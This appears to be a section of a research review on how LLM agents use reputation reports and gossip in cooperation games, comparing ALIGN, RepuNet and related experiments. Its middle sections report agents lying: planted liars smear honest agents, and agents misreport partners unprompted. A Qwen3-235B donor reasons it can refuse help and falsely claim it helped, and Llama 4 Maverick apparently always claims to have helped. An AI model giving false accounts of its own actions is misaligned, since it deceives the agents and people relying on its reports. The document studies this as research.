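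Telling the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning restored cooperation to 99% for o4-mini and to 100% for both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Four models still cooperated less with the binary signal than with messages, but each difference was about as large as its standard error or smaller. This is weak support for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that a binary signal can't fully replace language. The evidence is stronger that agents need to agree on what a report means. An agreed 0 or 1 works much like image scoring, which depends only on what the donor did, and for half of the models it worked as well as 150 words.

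Zhu and colleagues recognize that cooperation in ALIGN may depend partly on what the models learned about praise, blame and reputation from human writing. The prompts also tell agents to use the log to judge their partner's trustworthiness, and state that a message may affect how others treat a donor later. The experiment therefore tests whether agents use a reputation system described in the prompt, rather than whether they would invent one.

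### Defectors, liars and false self-reports

Zhu and colleagues first added an agent that always refused to help and never sent a message. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated, and most of their messages about it were negative. If everyone refused it after the first report, it could receive at most one donation, worth 5, while an agent in a fully cooperative group earns 16 over the game.

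The second test added two liars that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the liars. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to capable agents comparing the public messages with their own experience. If no pair met twice, as in the donation game, this experience could only concern the liars. An honest agent that helped a liar and then read a complaint that it had refused would know that the liar's messages were false. An honest agent that was refused help by a liar would know that the praise for that liar was false.

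This is a verbal form of TRAVOS's check on witnesses, and it has the same delay, because agents must first have their own dealings with a liar. An attack by two liars is also mild compared with those in the simulated markets, where up to 14 of 20 buyers lied.

The gap in Zhu and colleagues' proof also matters here. When A refuses to help a known cheat, the cheat writes the public report on A. The liars could exploit this, though the silent defector couldn't. A reader of the log can excuse A if it notices that the complaint comes from an agent with a bad reputation. Simple standing and stern judging excuse such refusals by rule, but in ALIGN this depends on whether the model makes the connection while reading dozens of messages.

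Agents also misreported without any instruction to lie. In one round, a recipient on Qwen3-235B accused a donor of defecting after the donor had helped it, and urged others to stop cooperating with that donor. A recipient on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused to help. Messages could also be vague about bad behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reasoning models used one of the three negative tones for 42.6% of the defections they saw, and the chat models for 38.2%.

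In a third test, donors could also publish their own account of their actions. The table compares this test with the main experiment and with two changes to the agents' setup, one removing the explanation of equilibria and the other removing the step in which agents save written reflections to memory.

| Model | Main experiment | No explanation of equilibria | No reflections | Donors also report |
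|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

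Self-reports made cooperation collapse for three of the eight models. Llama 4 Maverick helped in 15% of rounds and reported truthfully in 15%, as would happen if it always claimed to have helped. A donor on Qwen3-235B reasoned that with no earlier messages in the log, others would be unsure whom to believe, so it could refuse to help and lie about it. Zhu and colleagues describe ALIGN as robust to this kind of deception for most models, and cooperation stayed above 70% for four of them under every change in the table. For the others, small changes in the setup had large and sometimes opposite effects. Removing reflections raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation from 60% to 98% and reduced Kimi K2's from 73% to zero.

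### The same report, read by different models

Two agents can read the same accurate report and reach different opinions if they run on different models. The models that Pires and colleagues tested disagreed mostly about how to judge donors who met someone with a bad reputation. Each model was told its own earlier opinion of the recipient and could use or ignore it. Newer and larger models generally gave this opinion more weight, moving from image scoring toward simple standing. But models from the same family could differ greatly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule when the recipient had a bad reputation.

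In the donation version of the running example, image scoring counts 45% of B's acts as good and stern judging counts 65%. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, might therefore refuse B, while one running on Llama 3.3 70B, which is close to stern judging, might accept it. The two agents would disagree even though nobody had lied or made a mistake. Disagreements of this kind caused chains of refusals in the models with private opinions.

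Pires and colleagues also found that details that should not matter affected the judgements. Nearly all the models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and their judgements varied even more with the setting of the story. A numerical rule has this bias only if the ratings already contain it.

Instructions can change how a model judges. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximize cooperation, the models moved toward image scoring and condemned refusals to help more often, whoever the recipient was. In the simulations, image scoring produced less cooperation than stern judging, except when opinions were private. Asking models to imagine themselves in the donor's place had no consistent effect: Phi-4 became more lenient toward donors who refused to help bad recipients, while Llama 3.1 8B became harsher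 toward donors who helped them.

Agents may also condemn those who enforce a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish cheats and anyone who failed to punish them. When the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished the cheats. Horiguchi and colleagues attribute this to agents judging that the punishment disturbed order. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that the norms of such agents can't be worked out from the payoffs alone, because instructions and training also determine what the agents treat as important.

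### Finding out how much each source counted

In the five-agent example, FIRE's formula gives A's own record half of the weight, and Sreenivas and Rao's rule gives F2 a weight of 8%. RepuNet and ALIGN produce no such figures. A credibility rating of "very credible" doesn't specify how far a message moves the score, and the justification an ALIGN agent writes contains reasons but no weights. The model's stated reason also may not be the one that determined its judgment.

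The experiments that removed gossip don't measure how much weight agents gave it either. In RepuNet, removing gossip lowered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by only 0.03. Agents may have paid little attention to gossip, or they may have relied on it heavily but it mostly matched what they had seen themselves.

A researcher can estimate a source's influence by changing only that source. To measure F2's influence, the researcher would change F2's report from 6 good dealings out of 20 to 14 out of 20, leave A's notes unchanged, and record how often A deals with B in each case. Chen used this approach with scripted histories to study group favouritism. However, the result may hold only for one wording of the prompt. With GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting Chen's prompt in plainer prose cut the effect of past rounds from 3.77 points to −0.10.

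Influence may also depend on how much text the model has to read. ALIGN puts every message into each prompt, so 36 messages add at most 5,400 words. If each pair of 100 agents met once, there would be 4,950 messages and up to 742,500 words. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. That would keep prompts short, but it would also leave out the messages that show whether the agents who wrote them can be trusted.

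### Newer models

The models in the RepuNet and ALIGN experiments date from 2024 and 2025, one or two generations behind the strongest models of late 2026. Chen's October 2026 experiments include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Like GPT-6 Astra, the two Claude models split points almost evenly after reading real histories, which changed their favouritism by less than 0.1 points out of ten. The histories were plain records of who had given what to whom, so the results don't show how these models treat another agent's praise or criticism.

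More capable models may also have better options than gossip. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison across four social dilemmas, found that recent models consistently defect when they play only once, whether or not they reason first. It compared repeated play, reputation systems, third parties that decide on the players' behalf, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on the outcome. Contracts and third parties produced the most cooperation between capable models. Both need a way to enforce agreements, which agents in an open system may lack.
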